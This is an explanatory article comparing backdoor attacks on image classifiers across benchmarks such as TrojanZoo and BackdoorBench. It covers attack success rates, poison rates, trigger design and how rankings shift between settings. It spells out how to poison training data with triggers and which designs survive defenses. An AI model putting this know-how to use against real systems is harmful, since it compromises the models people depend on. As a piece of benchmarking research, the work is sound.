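# How backdoor attack rankings change with dataset, architecture, poison rate and training recipe

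## What a ranking of backdoor attacks compares

A backdoor attack on an image classifier makes the model give an answer the attacker chose whenever a picture contains a particular mark, called the trigger. The model still works normally on ordinary pictures. The trigger can be a white square in a corner, a faint pattern over the whole frame, or a slight bend in the image that few people would notice. In an early demonstration, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, trained a street-sign classifier that mistook stop signs for speed limit signs when they had a certain sticker on them.

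Many other attacks followed, and researchers wanted to know which were strongest. *TrojanZoo* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) and *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues) are benchmark suites that run many attacks under common conditions, so that anyone can rank them by how often they succeed. The order often changes when the conditions change. How much that matters depends on how each number in the ranking is calculated.

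### One attack from start to finish

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small color photographs in ten classes, including airplane, cat and truck. It has 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. Suppose an attacker wants a model to classify any image as an airplane. They pick 500 training images from the other nine classes, paint a white 3×3-pixel square in the lower right corner of each, and change the labels to "airplane". They leave the other 49,500 images unchanged.

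Someone else then trains a network on the whole collection in the usual way. The network learns what airplanes look like, and it also learns to associate a white corner with the label "airplane", because nothing else in those 500 pictures of cats and trucks predicts that label. If the attack has worked, when the attacker later gives the network a new picture of a cat with the same white corner, the network classifies it as "airplane".

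The poison rate is the share of all training images that the attacker has altered. With $M$ altered images out of $N$, it is $M/N$, here 500/50,000, or 1%. (Some papers write "poisoning ratio".)

Wu, Chen and colleagues tested this patch at this rate on PreAct-ResNet18, a common 18-layer network (*Supplementary Material of “BackdoorBench”*). The model classified 74.73% of triggered test images as the target class and 93.14% of ordinary ones correctly. The same network trained without poison reaches 93.90%, so the attack lowered ordinary accuracy by less than one percentage point, which few users would notice.

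### Two numbers, and why one is not enough

Write $f$ for the model, $x$ for a test image, $y$ for its true class, $t$ for the attacker's target class and $x'$ for the image with the trigger added. Then

$$\text{clean accuracy} = \frac{\text{number of test images with } f(x) = y}{\text{number of test images}}$$

$$\text{attack success rate (ASR)} = \frac{\text{number of test images with } y \neq t \text{ and } f(x') = t}{\text{number of test images with } y \neq t}$$

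The second formula leaves out images of the target class, since "airplane" is already the right answer for an airplane. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images in each of its 10 classes, so 9,000 remain, and an ASR of 74.73% means that the model classified about 6,726 of them as airplanes.

Excluding target-class images matters at the bottom of a ranking. If they stay in the count, a model with no working backdoor still scores about 10% on a dataset of ten classes and about 1% on a dataset of a hundred. Pang and colleagues define ASR as successful trials over total trials. One of their attacks, which nearly failed with the trigger they used, scored 10.3% on CIFAR-10 and 1.0% on the hundred-class CIFAR-100, as one would expect if the trials included the target class. A nearly failed run in BackdoorBench, the white patch at a 0.1% poison rate, scored 1.23% on CIFAR-10. A CIFAR-10 score of about 10%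 in Pang and colleagues' suite and one of about 1% in BackdoorBench can therefore both mean that the attack failed.

ASR alone is easy to maximize. A CIFAR-10 model that labels every image "airplane" has an ASR of 100% if airplane is the target class, but its clean accuracy is only 10%. Wu and colleagues list a run in which a badly tuned defense left a model with those same two scores. In Gu and colleagues' account of the attack, the user tests the model on held-out images and rejects it if its accuracy falls below a set level, so the attacker has to keep clean accuracy above that level.

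Clean accuracy alone is no better a measure. The 0.1% run had a clean accuracy of 93.61%, higher than the 1% run's, but its model had almost no backdoor.

Anyone who ranks attacks by ASR therefore assumes that they all reduce clean accuracy by similarly small amounts. In some of their tests, Pang and colleagues keep the loss of clean accuracy below three points for every attack and then compare ASR. Wu and colleagues report both figures and plot one against the other, leaving the reader to decide how to weigh ASR against accuracy.

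### Attackers of unequal power

The CIFAR-10 case was a data-poisoning attack, in which the attacker could change only the training data. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) describe a particularly weak attacker, who knows neither the model nor the rest of the training data and can only add a few images. Adding about 50 images to a face-recognition set of around 600,000, a poison rate of less than 0.01%, gave an ASR above 90%.

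In a training-controlled attack, the attacker also runs or alters the training. Gu and colleagues considered a company that pays a dishonest outside party to train its model. That party could change the learning rate or even set the network's weights by hand, but Gu and colleagues mostly just poisoned the data, so Wu and colleagues class their attack, BadNets, as data poisoning. In TrojanZoo's version of BadNets, the attacker instead retrains a clean network on triggered images and supplies the finished network for other people to build on.

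Attacks also differ in how they label the altered images. The white-corner attack is dirty-label because it labels pictures of cats "airplane", which a person looking through the data might well notice. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, object to dirty-label attacks for this reason and propose a clean-label attack, which alters only images that already belong to the target class and leaves their labels correct. This is harder to do because the network can learn to classify a real airplane with a white corner from the airplane alone, without using the corner. Turner and colleagues therefore make the altered images hard to classify, so that the network relies on the trigger.

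Clean-label attacks also have a lower maximum poison rate, because they can alter only images in the target class. That class makes up 10% of the training set on CIFAR-10 but only 1% on CIFAR-100. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) therefore had to run their one clean-label attack at fewer poison rates than the others in *SoK*, a review of how researchers test backdoor defenses.

Even where a high poison rate is possible, it can lower the model's accuracy on clean images. At 10% on CIFAR-10, a clean-label attacker has altered every airplane in the training set. Wu and colleagues tested this rate on a vision transformer that reaches 96.56% clean accuracy without poison. Two clean-label attacks lowered that to about 87%, while the dirty-label attack Blended left it at 96.47%. The drop of nearly ten points is about what one would see if the model had stopped recognizing ordinary airplanes, which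 make up a tenth of the test set.

Ranking all these attacks in one list compares the attackers' levels of access as well as their methods. If a training-controlled attack ranks above a clean-label one, it may have a better trigger, or it may only have benefited from an attacker who ran the training, while the clean-label attacker could not even change a label. The opposite result is more informative, because greater access cannot explain why the clean-label attack did better. BackdoorBench also trains its training-controlled attacks with a different learning-rate schedule (the plan by which training steps shrink over time), so comparisons between these attacks and the others also reflect a difference in how the networks were trained.

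### The attacks by name

*BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes an enlarged suite of sixteen attacks, up from the original eight. TrojanZoo has eight, some of which are also in BackdoorBench. The table also includes AdvDoor and Narcissus, which Abad and colleagues tested. The last column gives the least capable attacker who could carry out each attack.

| Attack | What the trigger looks like | Attacker |
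|---|---|---|
| BadNets | A small patch, the same in every image and always in the same place. | Data poisoning, dirty-label |
| Blended | A second picture laid faintly over the whole image. BackdoorBench uses Hello Kitty. | Data poisoning, dirty-label |
| Targeted-Backdoor | A small patch that works wherever it sits in the image. | Data poisoning, dirty-label |
| LF (low frequency) | Smooth, faint noise over the whole image, without the sharp detail many triggers leave behind. | Data poisoning, dirty-label |
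| SSBA (sample-specific backdoor attack) | A nearly invisible change that differs from image to image. | Data poisoning, dirty-label |
| AdvDoor | One faint noise pattern, shared by all images, of a kind that misleads networks even without a backdoor. | Data poisoning, dirty-label |
| LC (label-consistent) | A small patch. The training images that carry it are also slightly distorted. | Data poisoning, clean-label |
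| SIG | A faint wave pattern, like ripples, across the whole image. | Data poisoning, clean-label |
| Reflection (also ReFool) | A ghostly second image, like a reflection in a window. | Data poisoning, clean-label |
| Narcissus | Faint noise over the image. | Data poisoning, clean-label |
| Input-aware | A visible pattern that a second network draws afresh for each image. | Training-controlled |
| WaNet | No added mark. The image bends very slightly. | Training-controlled |
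| BppAttack | Fewer distinct colors, so that the image looks a little coarser. | Training-controlled |
| TrojanNN | A small patch whose pattern strongly excites chosen units inside the network. | Training-controlled |
| Latent Backdoor | A small patch, tied to the network's internal representation of the target class so that the backdoor can survive later retraining. | Training-controlled |
| IMC (input-model co-optimization) | A small patch whose pattern the attacker adjusts together with the network's weights. | Training-controlled |
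| ESB (embarrassingly simple backdoor) | A small patch. An extra module in the network looks for it and overrides the normal answer. | Training-controlled |
| ABE (adversarial backdoor embedding) | A small patch. Training makes triggered and clean images look alike inside the network, to get past defenses. | Training-controlled |

Attack names are not always consistent between suites. BackdoorBench's Blended and TrojanZoo's Targeted-Backdoor both come from the paper by Chen and colleagues, but the first uses a faint overlay and the second a movable patch. Reflection covers the whole image in BackdoorBench, while TrojanZoo shrinks it to a small patch like its other triggers.

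TrojanZoo also describes triggers by their transparency, from 0 for an opaque trigger to 1 for an invisible one. BackdoorBench blends a Hello Kitty image into the original image at 20% strength, which would be a transparency of 0.8.

### Datasets and networks

Most of the results come from five image datasets. The last column of the table gives the size of one class, which sets the highest poison rate a clean-label attacker can reach.

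| Dataset | Content | Classes | Training images | Image size in pixels | One class as share of training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Animals and vehicles | 10 | 50,000 | 32×32 | 10% |
| CIFAR-100 | Everyday objects, animals, plants | 100 | 50,000 | 32×32 | 1% |
| GTSRB | German traffic signs | 43 | 39,209 | 32×32 | About 2% on average; classes are uneven |
| Tiny ImageNet | Reduced version of ImageNet | 200 | 100,000 | 64×64 | 0.5% |
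| ImageNet | Photographs of all kinds | 1,000 | About 1.3 million | Usually 224×224 | About 0.1% |

BackdoorBench's dataset table lists CIFAR-100 images as 64×64, but the originals are 32×32. TrojanZoo's "ImageNet" results use a subset of ten classes, which are much easier to classify than the full thousand.

The networks belong to six main families:

- VGG is a plain stack of convolutional layers, which scan the image for local patterns.
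- ResNet adds shortcuts that carry a layer's input past the layer. PreAct-ResNet18 is a variant of it.
- DenseNet passes each layer's output on to all later layers in the same block.
- EfficientNet is a convolutional family that grows in depth, width and image resolution together.
- ConvNeXt is a newer convolutional design that borrows ideas from transformers.
- The vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into square tiles and relates every tile to every other.

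A setting is one combination of dataset, architecture, poison rate and training recipe, plus a defense if there is one. The recipe covers the optimizer, learning rate, number of epochs (passes through the data), data augmentation (random changes to the training images, such as crops), starting weights, and how poisoned images are mixed with clean ones. Each ranking applies to one setting or to an average over several.

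### Dominance, rank reversal and Kendall's tau

Attack A dominates attack B over a set of settings if A's ASR is at least as high as B's in every setting and higher in at least one. This is the simplest sense in which one attack can be stronger than another.

Blended dominates BadNets on ASR in Wu and colleagues' results for CIFAR-10 and PreAct-ResNet18. Its ASR is higher at all five poison rates, from 56.11% against 1.23% at the lowest rate (0.1%) to 99.92% against 95.03% at the highest (10%). It does not dominate if its clean accuracy must also be at least as high, because at the 0.5% poison rate Blended has 93.68% and BadNets 93.76%. That difference is eight of the 10,000 test images, so a sensible definition of dominance needs some tolerance.

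Five is also a small number of settings. The first BackdoorBench crossed five poison rates with four datasets and five networks, for a hundred settings before counting defenses, and a clear loss in any one of them would end Blended's dominance.

Such a loss is a rank reversal: A beats B in one setting and loses to B in another. TrojanZoo's figures contain one. Pang and colleagues measured these values of ASR with a 3×3 trigger:

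| Attack | CIFAR-10, transparency 0.8 | Ten-class ImageNet, transparency 0 |
|---|---|---|
| TrojanNN | 91.5% | 95.2% |
| BadNets | 72.4% | 90.0% |
| Reflection | 52.1% | 94.6% |

TrojanNN ranks first both times, but BadNets and Reflection swap positions. The dataset and the transparency changed together, so the reversal cannot be attributed to either one alone.

Kendall's tau turns this kind of comparison into a number. Take every pair of attacks and check whether the two rankings put the pair in the same order. With $n$ attacks, $C$ pairs in agreement and $D$ in disagreement,

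$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Identical rankings give 1 and exactly opposite rankings give −1. Three attacks make three pairs. The rankings above agree on TrojanNN against BadNets and on TrojanNN against Reflection, and disagree on BadNets against Reflection, so tau is (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33. (Attacks with equal scores need a corrected version of the formula.)

With so few attacks, tau depends heavily on which ones are included. ESB scored 10.3% in the CIFAR-10 setting and 100.0% in the ImageNet one, since it hardly works unless its trigger is opaque. If ESB replaces Reflection, two of the three pairs switch order between the two settings and tau falls to −0.33, even though the scores of TrojanNN and BadNets are unchanged. Tau also does not account for the size of the gaps between scores, so TrojanNN's 0.6-point lead over Reflection on ImageNet counts as much as its 39.4-point lead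 on CIFAR-10.

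## The view that some attacks are stronger by design

BadNets uses a fixed trigger that the attacker picks at the start. Other attacks adjust the trigger until it works well on a particular network, and a few adjust the trigger and the network together. One view is that this difference explains most of the rankings. If so, an attack that optimizes its trigger should generally beat one that doesn't, whatever the dataset or network, and reversals should mostly occur between attacks of similar design.

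Pang and colleagues come close to this view in TrojanZoo. They recommend running attacks in order of increasing strength, starting with those that train only the model, then those that partly optimize the trigger, then those that optimize both model and trigger, and finally those built to evade a particular defense. Their experiments are also the best evidence for the view, because several change one factor at a time.

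### How TrojanZoo compares attacks

Pang and colleagues posted TrojanZoo in 2020 and published it in 2022, so its eight attacks are the leading ones of that time. For each attack in each setting, they trained 10 backdoored networks and tested each on 100 pairs of images, one with the trigger and one without. Each ASR they report is therefore an average over 1,000 triggered images. In the main comparisons, they enforced the three-point limit on lost clean accuracy by capping the number of optimization steps. Unless they say otherwise, they used a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10.

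Every trigger goes into the image through the same formula. The mask $m$ is 1 for pixels the trigger leaves alone and 0 for pixels it covers, $p$ is the trigger's pattern, and $\alpha$ is its transparency:

$$x' = m \odot x + (1-m) \odot [\alpha x + (1-\alpha)p]$$

The symbol $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. Suppose a white trigger (brightness 255) covers a pixel of brightness 100. An opaque trigger turns the pixel fully white. At transparency 0.8 its brightness becomes 131, and at 0.9 about 116, which is hard to notice. (Pang and colleagues print $\alpha$ and $1-\alpha$ the other way round, but their experiments treat 0 as opaque. The paper that introduced IMC, by Pang, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *A Tale of Evil Twins*, also gives the trigger a weight of one minus its transparency.)

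The attacker then looks for a trigger $r$ and network weights $\theta$ that minimize

$$L(r,\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x'), t) + \lambda\,\ell(f_\theta(x), y)\big], \qquad r \in \mathcal{R}$$

Here $\ell$ is a penalty for wrong answers. The first term is large when the network fails to assign triggered images to the target class $t$, and the second is large when it misclassifies clean images. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much clean accuracy counts. $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of triggers the attacker may use, which may be limited in size, shape and transparency. BadNets fixes the trigger $r$ and trains only $\theta$. TrojanNN tunes the trigger first and then trains $\theta$, while IMC keeps changing both.

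### Trigger size and transparency

At transparency 0.8, enlarging the trigger from 2×2 to 5×5 pixels raised the ASR of most attacks by less than ten points, but Reflection gained more than 30. Pang and colleagues suggest this is because Reflection's trigger has to be a reflection of another image, which can vary more in a larger patch. With an opaque trigger, even a single pixel often gave an ASR above 95%, although they let clean accuracy drop by up to five points in that test.

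Transparency mattered much more. With a 3×3 trigger, the ASR of most attacks fell sharply once transparency passed 0.6, while Latent Backdoor and IMC hardly changed. These are the CIFAR-10 scores for five of the attacks:

| Attack | ASR, opaque trigger | ASR, transparency 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 94.5% | 72.4% |
| TrojanNN | 100.0% | 91.5% |
| Reflection | 100.0% | 52.1% or 79.2% |
| Latent Backdoor | 100.0% | 100.0% |
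| IMC | 100.0% | 100.0% |

(Pang and colleagues give two different scores for Reflection in what appears to be the same setting.)

With an opaque trigger, four of the five attacks tie. At a transparency of 0.8 the attacks separate, and BadNets, TrojanNN and IMC rank in the order the view predicts. IMC was also the only attack that still worked with a faint trigger on the ten-class ImageNet subset.

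The other attacks fit this view less well. Pang and colleagues count Reflection and Targeted-Backdoor among the attacks that optimize their triggers, but these two optimize how natural the trigger looks. Targeted-Backdoor, which also has to work wherever the patch is placed, scored only 11.5% at transparency 0.8. Pang and colleagues list Latent Backdoor as an attack that does not optimize its trigger, yet it tied with IMC. Their parameter settings do include an optimizer that runs before Latent Backdoor trains the network, so their code may tune the trigger anyway. The view should therefore be narrowed to say that optimization helps if its goal is a higher ASR.

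### Three versions of BadNets

Any two named attacks differ in several ways, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of optimizing the trigger. Pang and colleagues avoided this problem by building three versions of BadNets. They used a fixed trigger pattern in the first, optimized the pattern before training the network in the second, and optimized the pattern and network together in the third. At transparency 0.9, the third version's ASR was more than 60 points higher than the first's.

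This is the strongest single result for the view, because the three versions differ only in how they choose the pattern. The gap was largest for faint triggers, as expected, since an opaque BadNets trigger already scores 94.5%, which leaves little room for improvement.

Pang and colleagues also varied the share of training images with the trigger and traced how much clean accuracy fell as each attack's ASR rose. IMC had the best trade-off, but they rescaled each attack's results to a 0–1 range, so the curves show how quickly each attack approaches its own best ASR, not which attack reaches the highest ASR.

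### Why joint optimization should help

Part of the reason is almost trivial. An attacker who searches over triggers and weights together could always choose the BadNets trigger $r_0$ and the weights that go with it. The best result of the joint search therefore can't be worse than the best result with that trigger fixed:

$$\min_{r \in \mathcal{R},\,\theta} L(r,\theta) \;\le\; \min_{\theta} L(r_0,\theta) \quad \text{for any } r_0 \in \mathcal{R}$$

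This holds only if both attackers choose from the same set of triggers, and only for exact minima, which neural network training rarely finds. It also doesn't establish how big the advantage is.

In practice IMC alternates between changing the pattern to reduce the loss, with the network held fixed, and retraining the network, with the pattern held fixed. TrojanNN does each step once. It picks a pattern that activates certain neurons, then retrains the network. Retraining can change which neurons the pattern activates, so the pattern may no longer suit the finished network. *A Tale of Evil Twins* compares TrojanNN with a version that alternates like IMC. On traffic signs, with a trigger 40% as wide as the image and a transparency of 0.7, the alternating version's success rate was 39 points higher. On CIFAR-10, with a trigger 30% as wide as the image and a transparency of 0.2, the two differed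 by 36 points. The 95% confidence threshold for success in these tests is stricter than the usual ASR, so neither gap is directly comparable with TrojanZoo's.

The paper also gives a geometric argument for a large advantage, which treats the network as a boundary between two classes. An attacker can get an image onto the wrong side by moving the image with a trigger or by moving the boundary with poisoning. Moving the boundary creates a bump, and any clean images inside the bump end up on the wrong side too. If the trigger moves the image a fraction $z$ of the way to the boundary, the bump only needs to be $1-z$ times as high.

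The volume of a shallow, rounded bump shrinks faster than its height. In three dimensions, halving the height leaves about a quarter of the volume, and with more dimensions the drop is steeper. Write $V(z)$ for the volume that remains. The paper defines the leverage of the trigger as the share of damage it saves, divided by the share of the distance it covers:

$$\phi = \frac{1 - V(z)/V(0)}{z}$$

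Halving the bump in three dimensions gives $\phi = (1 - 0.25)/0.5 = 1.5$. Pang, Shen and their coauthors prove that $\phi$ is greater than 1 for every $z$ between 0 and 1, so a small change to the image always reduces the damage to the model by a disproportionate amount. The proof assumes two classes, a flat boundary between them before the attack, evenly spread images near that boundary and a single image to misclassify. A backdoor trigger has to work on thousands of different images, so the proof is at best a guide to how backdoor attacks behave.

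Their experiments on single images do agree with it. On photographs of skin lesions, they first changed only the image, using a fifth of the distortion that an attack on the image alone would need, and the network's average confidence in the wrong class was about 25%. When they changed only the model, using a fifth of the damage that an attack on the model alone would need, the confidence was about 40%. When they did both, it was more than 80%, well above the sum of the two.

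### Scattering the trigger pixels

TrojanZoo also contains the best evidence against a fixed order. Pang and colleagues replaced the 3×3 square with nine pixels at random positions and ran five attacks again:

| Attack | ASR, square trigger | ASR, scattered trigger |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 72.4% | 97.6% |
| TrojanNN | 91.5% | 98.5% |
| Reflection | 79.2% | 92.7% |
| Latent Backdoor | 100.0% | 97.6% |
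| IMC | 100.0% | 94.5% |

IMC drops from a tie for first place to fourth, and BadNets rises from last to a tie for second. Of the ten pairs of attacks, four keep their order, four reverse it and two are tied in one of the columns, so Kendall's tau is 0. (With Reflection's other score of 52.1%, tau would be about 0.22.)

With scattered pixels, BadNets leads IMC by 3.1 points, more than the choice of test images would normally produce. Chance differences in training could account for some of that lead, since Pang and colleagues don't report how much the ten networks varied in this test. Chance is a much less plausible explanation for the 25.2 points BadNets gained just from scattering the trigger's pixels. That gain is nearly as large as IMC's 27.6-point lead over BadNets with the square trigger.

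Pang and colleagues suggest that removing the limit on trigger shape gives attacks more room to optimize. That can't explain BadNets' gain, because BadNets doesn't optimize its trigger, and it makes IMC's fall harder to understand. If IMC's joint search had found the best scattered trigger and weights, its loss would have been at least as low as BadNets'. Either the search didn't find them, or a lower loss didn't lead to a higher ASR. BadNets may have gained because nine isolated faint dots look less like anything in a natural photograph than a faint square does, but the experiment doesn't test this.

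A design choice outside the optimization was therefore enough to eliminate IMC's lead, even with the dataset, network and number of trigger pixels unchanged. The three versions of BadNets still show that tuning the pattern helps a great deal at high transparency, but not that an attack with a tuned pattern beats every attack with a fixed one.

### When the attacker cannot train the network

IMC can tune its trigger only if the attacker knows how small changes to the pattern affect the target network. TrojanZoo's attackers know this because they train the network and hand it to the victim. Pang and colleagues say that poisoning a victim's training data adds constraints, and they leave that case for later work.

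An attacker who can only poison data has to choose the trigger before the victim trains the network. They can tune it on a stand-in network, but the victim's weights will be different. The inequality above doesn't apply here, because the attacker doesn't choose $\theta$. TrojanZoo's ranking may still hold for such attackers, but its experiments can't establish that.

More recent results show how much access matters. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues, 2026) tested ten attacks with a ResNet18 on four datasets. Two of them, Narcissus and Grond, are clean-label attacks that optimize their triggers or poisoned images. At a poison rate of 0.3%, BadNets beat Grond on all four datasets and Narcissus on three. On CIFAR-100, BadNets scored 99.8%, Grond 43.5% and Narcissus 33.1%. Narcissus beat BadNets on Tiny ImageNet, 98.97% to 94.04%.

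BadNets could change labels, so this isn't a fair test of optimization, but it does show that optimizing an attack often fails to make up for being unable to change labels. DFST, whose attacker has more control over training, matched or beat BadNets on all four datasets at the same rate. Tajalli and colleagues warn against reading their results as a ranking of attack strength, because the attackers' access differs so much.

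Comparing attacks under the same level of attacker access can require changing them. WaNet normally acts throughout training, but *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) limits its comparison to data poisoning, so it runs WaNet only once to produce a fixed poisoned dataset. The original attack may still be strong even if this version does badly.

### Two recent attacks that report leading results

If optimized attacks are generally stronger, the newest ones should rank highest when all attacks target the same model under the same conditions. Wang, Li and Wong (2026) provide a good test in *DSA*. Their Density-aware Sample-specific Attack (DSA) is a dirty-label data-poisoning attack that trains a second network to give each image its own faint trigger, which changes no pixel by more than 4 of 255 brightness levels.

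The idea behind it comes from asking what an ideal classifier would learn from poisoned data. Let $\rho$ be the poison rate, $p(x)$ how common an image like $x$ is among clean images, $q(x)$ how common it is among triggered ones, and $c(x)$ the probability that a clean image like $x$ belongs to the target class. The classifier's probability for the target class is then

$$\mu(x) = \frac{(1-\rho)\,p(x)\,c(x) + \rho\,q(x)}{(1-\rho)\,p(x) + \rho\,q(x)}$$

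If the poison rate is 1% and images like $x$ are 1,000 times as common among triggered images as among clean ones, the classifier gives the target class a probability of about 91%, even if no clean image like $x$ belongs to that class. DSA therefore moves triggered images to places where clean images are rare. A white square in the corner can meet the same condition without any optimization if clean photographs almost never contain one.

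Wang and colleagues compared DSA with six attacks: BadNets, Blended, SSBA, BppAttack, Adaptive-Blend (a variant of Blended designed to make the network represent triggered and clean images similarly) and WaveAttack (which hides its trigger in an image's fine detail). They tested all seven on four datasets at three poison rates, from 0.5% to 5%, for a total of 12 combinations. The target class and victim training procedure were the same for every attack, but the other six otherwise kept the default settings from their own papers.

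Without a defense, DSA had the highest ASR outright in only one of 12 settings, by 0.01 points. It tied for first in four and trailed in seven. BadNets, the oldest and simplest rival, beat DSA in five settings, tied with it in three and lost in four. The two were always within four points of each other because both were close to 100%. BadNets' largest lead was on CIFAR-10 at a poison rate of 0.5% (99.97% against 97.78%), and DSA's was at the same rate on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits (100% against 96.12%).

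The results are very different once the victim tries to remove the backdoor. Wang and colleagues tested three defenses in 12 settings, each of which retrains all or part of the network on a small set of clean images. DSA had the highest remaining ASR in 33 of the 36 comparisons. On CIFAR-10 at a 5% poison rate, the defense they consider strongest left DSA with an ASR of 87.80% and the best rival, WaveAttack, with 13.80%. Wang and colleagues argue that clean images give the defense little information about the regions where DSA puts its triggered images, so retraining on them doesn't undo what the network learned there. If they are right, DSA's design makes the backdoor harder to remove but not more effective before a defense is applied.

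Their tables appear to contain a copying error. At poison rates of 0.5% and 1%, WaveAttack has exactly the same clean accuracy and ASR on CIFAR-10 as on GTSRB, to two decimals. Leaving out the duplicated GTSRB results would turn one of DSA's seven losses into a lead, so the overall comparison would hardly change.

The second attack, Eminence, tunes one faint trigger that gathers images near the boundaries between classes. In *The Eminence in Shadow*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) report that it beat nine rivals on three datasets, but they used the same poison rate, 0.01%, in all three comparisons. Only two of those rivals, BadNets and Blended, are also among the six attacks that Wang and colleagues ran under one training procedure, and neither paper tests the other's attack. Feng and colleagues don't describe how they trained the networks for the rival attacks, so it isn't clear whether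 the networks were trained the same way for all ten attacks.

Reported results for BadNets also differ. Feng and colleagues list 7% as the lowest poison rate at which its ASR exceeds 90%. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet18, Wang and colleagues measured an ASR of 99.97% at a poison rate of 0.5%, and Tajalli and colleagues measured 100% at 0.3%. Some of a new attack's reported lead over BadNets may therefore come from comparing it with a weak version of BadNets.

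## The view that an attack's strength depends on the setting

Wang and colleagues measured an attack success rate (ASR) of 99.97% for BadNets on CIFAR-10 at a 0.5% poison rate. Wu and colleagues measured only 50.06% on the same dataset at the same poison rate, using a very similar network. The gap is too large to be luck, so a difference in the training or in the details of the trigger must explain it.

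A second view takes such results at face value. On this view, BadNets is strong or weak only against a particular network, trained in a particular way on particular data. ASR is measured on a trained network, and the trigger is only one of the things that shaped that network.

The disagreement with the first view is easier to see if the ASR of attack $a$ in setting $s$ is split into four parts:

$$\text{ASR}(a,s) = m + d_a + e_s + g_{a,s}$$

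Here $m$ is the average over all attacks and settings, $d_a$ is how much better attack $a$ does than the average attack, and $e_s$ is how easy setting $s$ is for attacks in general. The interaction term, $g_{a,s}$, is how well attack $a$ suits setting $s$ in particular. If it were always zero, a harder setting would lower every attack's score by the same amount and the ranking would never change. On the first view, differences in $d_a$ usually outweigh the interaction, while on the second, the interaction is often large enough to reverse the order.

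Changes in the gaps between attacks aren't enough to show whether an attack's strength depends on the setting. Attack success rate (ASR) can't exceed 100%, so strong attacks score close together in easy settings whichever view is right. This ceiling can shrink a gap but not reverse it, so a large rank reversal requires a real interaction between attack and setting.

### BackdoorBench and its versions

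Wu and colleagues built BackdoorBench because papers on new attacks used such different settings that comparing their results could mislead. For the 2022 version, they ran each of eight attacks with no defense and against each of nine defenses. They repeated these tests on four datasets and five networks at poison rates of 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 10%, for a total of 8,000 evaluations.

That number is the size of the full grid, but some cells have to be empty. For example, clean-label attacks can't reach a 5% poison rate on CIFAR-100. The ANP defense needs batch-normalization layers (which rescale the signals inside a network), and the VGG-19 in this version has none.

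| | 2022 version | 2024 version |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks implemented | 8 | 20 |
| Attacks tested | 8 | 12 |
| Defenses tested | 9 | 16 |
| Networks | PreAct-ResNet18, VGG-19, EfficientNet-B3, MobileNetV3-Large, DenseNet-161 | PreAct-ResNet18, VGG-19 with batch normalization, ConvNeXt-tiny, ViT-B/16 |
| Evaluations | 8,000 | 11,492 |

The suite grew during 2024 from the 16 attacks of an earlier draft to 20. Both versions use the same four datasets and five poison rates. A full grid for the 2024 version would have 15,360 evaluations even without the undefended runs, so at least a quarter of it is missing. Much of the gap probably comes from clean-label attacks and from defenses that need batch normalization, which ConvNeXt and the vision transformer don't normally use.

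Wu and colleagues published the journal version in August 2025. It has the same 20 attacks and 11,492 evaluations but 23 analysis tools instead of 18, so it seems to add analysis methods more than new runs. It also links to the project's website, which has a leaderboard of the results and trained models to download.

Two choices affect how far the results can be trusted. Wu and colleagues trained most networks only once, with the random seed fixed at zero. When they repeated the CIFAR-10 runs on PreAct-ResNet18 with five seeds, the scores mostly varied little. They also kept each attack's parameters, such as patch size, the same across most settings. Where the original paper recommended no value, they looked for one that roughly reproduced its published result, then used it everywhere else.

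### What one-factor tests miss

Researchers can study settings with less compute by picking a baseline and changing one thing at a time. The table below shows what can go wrong, using invented ASRs for two attacks, A and B.

| Invented numbers | 10% poison rate | 1% poison rate |
|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | A 95%, B 90% | A 85%, B 75% |
| Network 2 | A 90%, B 85% | A 30%, B 70% |

Changing one factor at a time can miss a reversal in the ranking. Suppose attack A leads attack B by 5 points on network 1 at a 10% poison rate. A leads by 10 points if a researcher lowers only the poison rate, and by 5 if they switch only the network. The researcher would reasonably conclude that A is stronger and that neither factor matters much. If the effects of the two changes simply added up, A would lead by 10 + 5 − 5 = 10 points when both were made. Instead, B leads by 40. Only a crossed design, which tests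 every combination, includes this case.

Something very similar happens in BackdoorBench. Wu and colleagues measured these values for LC and BadNets on CIFAR-10, with no defense:

| Measured ASR | 10% poison rate | 1% poison rate |
|---|---|---|
| PreAct-ResNet18 | LC 99.92%, BadNets 95.03% | LC 90.63%, BadNets 74.73% |
| VGG-19 | LC 97.46%, BadNets 95.93% | LC 12.82%, BadNets 83.98% |

LC leads BadNets in three of the four cells. If the effects of the separate changes added up, LC would lead in the fourth by about 13 points, but it trails by 71. That is far more than one would expect from an unlucky run. BadNets also beats LC on VGG-19 at a 5% poison rate, by 94.36% to 43.06%. Both are data-poisoning attacks trained on the same schedule, so the reversal doesn't come from one attacker controlling the training.

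The 10% column does flatter LC, because poisoning the whole target class leaves its clean accuracy about seven points below BadNets' on both networks.

### Which attack leads in each setting

The supplement to the 2022 version lists every CIFAR-10 result, which covers 25 undefended settings. This table gives the attack with the highest ASR in each. (MobileNetV3-Large is a compact convolutional network meant for phones.)

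| Network | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreAct-ResNet18 | Blended, 56.1% | Blended, 93.3% | Blended, 94.9% | Blended, 99.6% | Blended and LC, 99.9% |
| VGG-19 | Input-aware, 48.2% | Input-aware, 75.3% | Blended, 89.5% | Blended, 98.0% | SIG, 99.8% |
| EfficientNet-B3 | SIG, 41.7% | LF, 22.3% | LF, 24.9% | SIG, 99.1% | SIG, 99.7% |
| MobileNetV3-Large | SIG, 41.3% | Blended, 78.3% | Input-aware, 90.7% | Blended, 97.3% | Blended, 98.8% |
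| DenseNet-161 | Input-aware, 33.7% | Input-aware, 83.6% | SIG, 82.7% | Blended, 96.6% | Blended, 98.8% |

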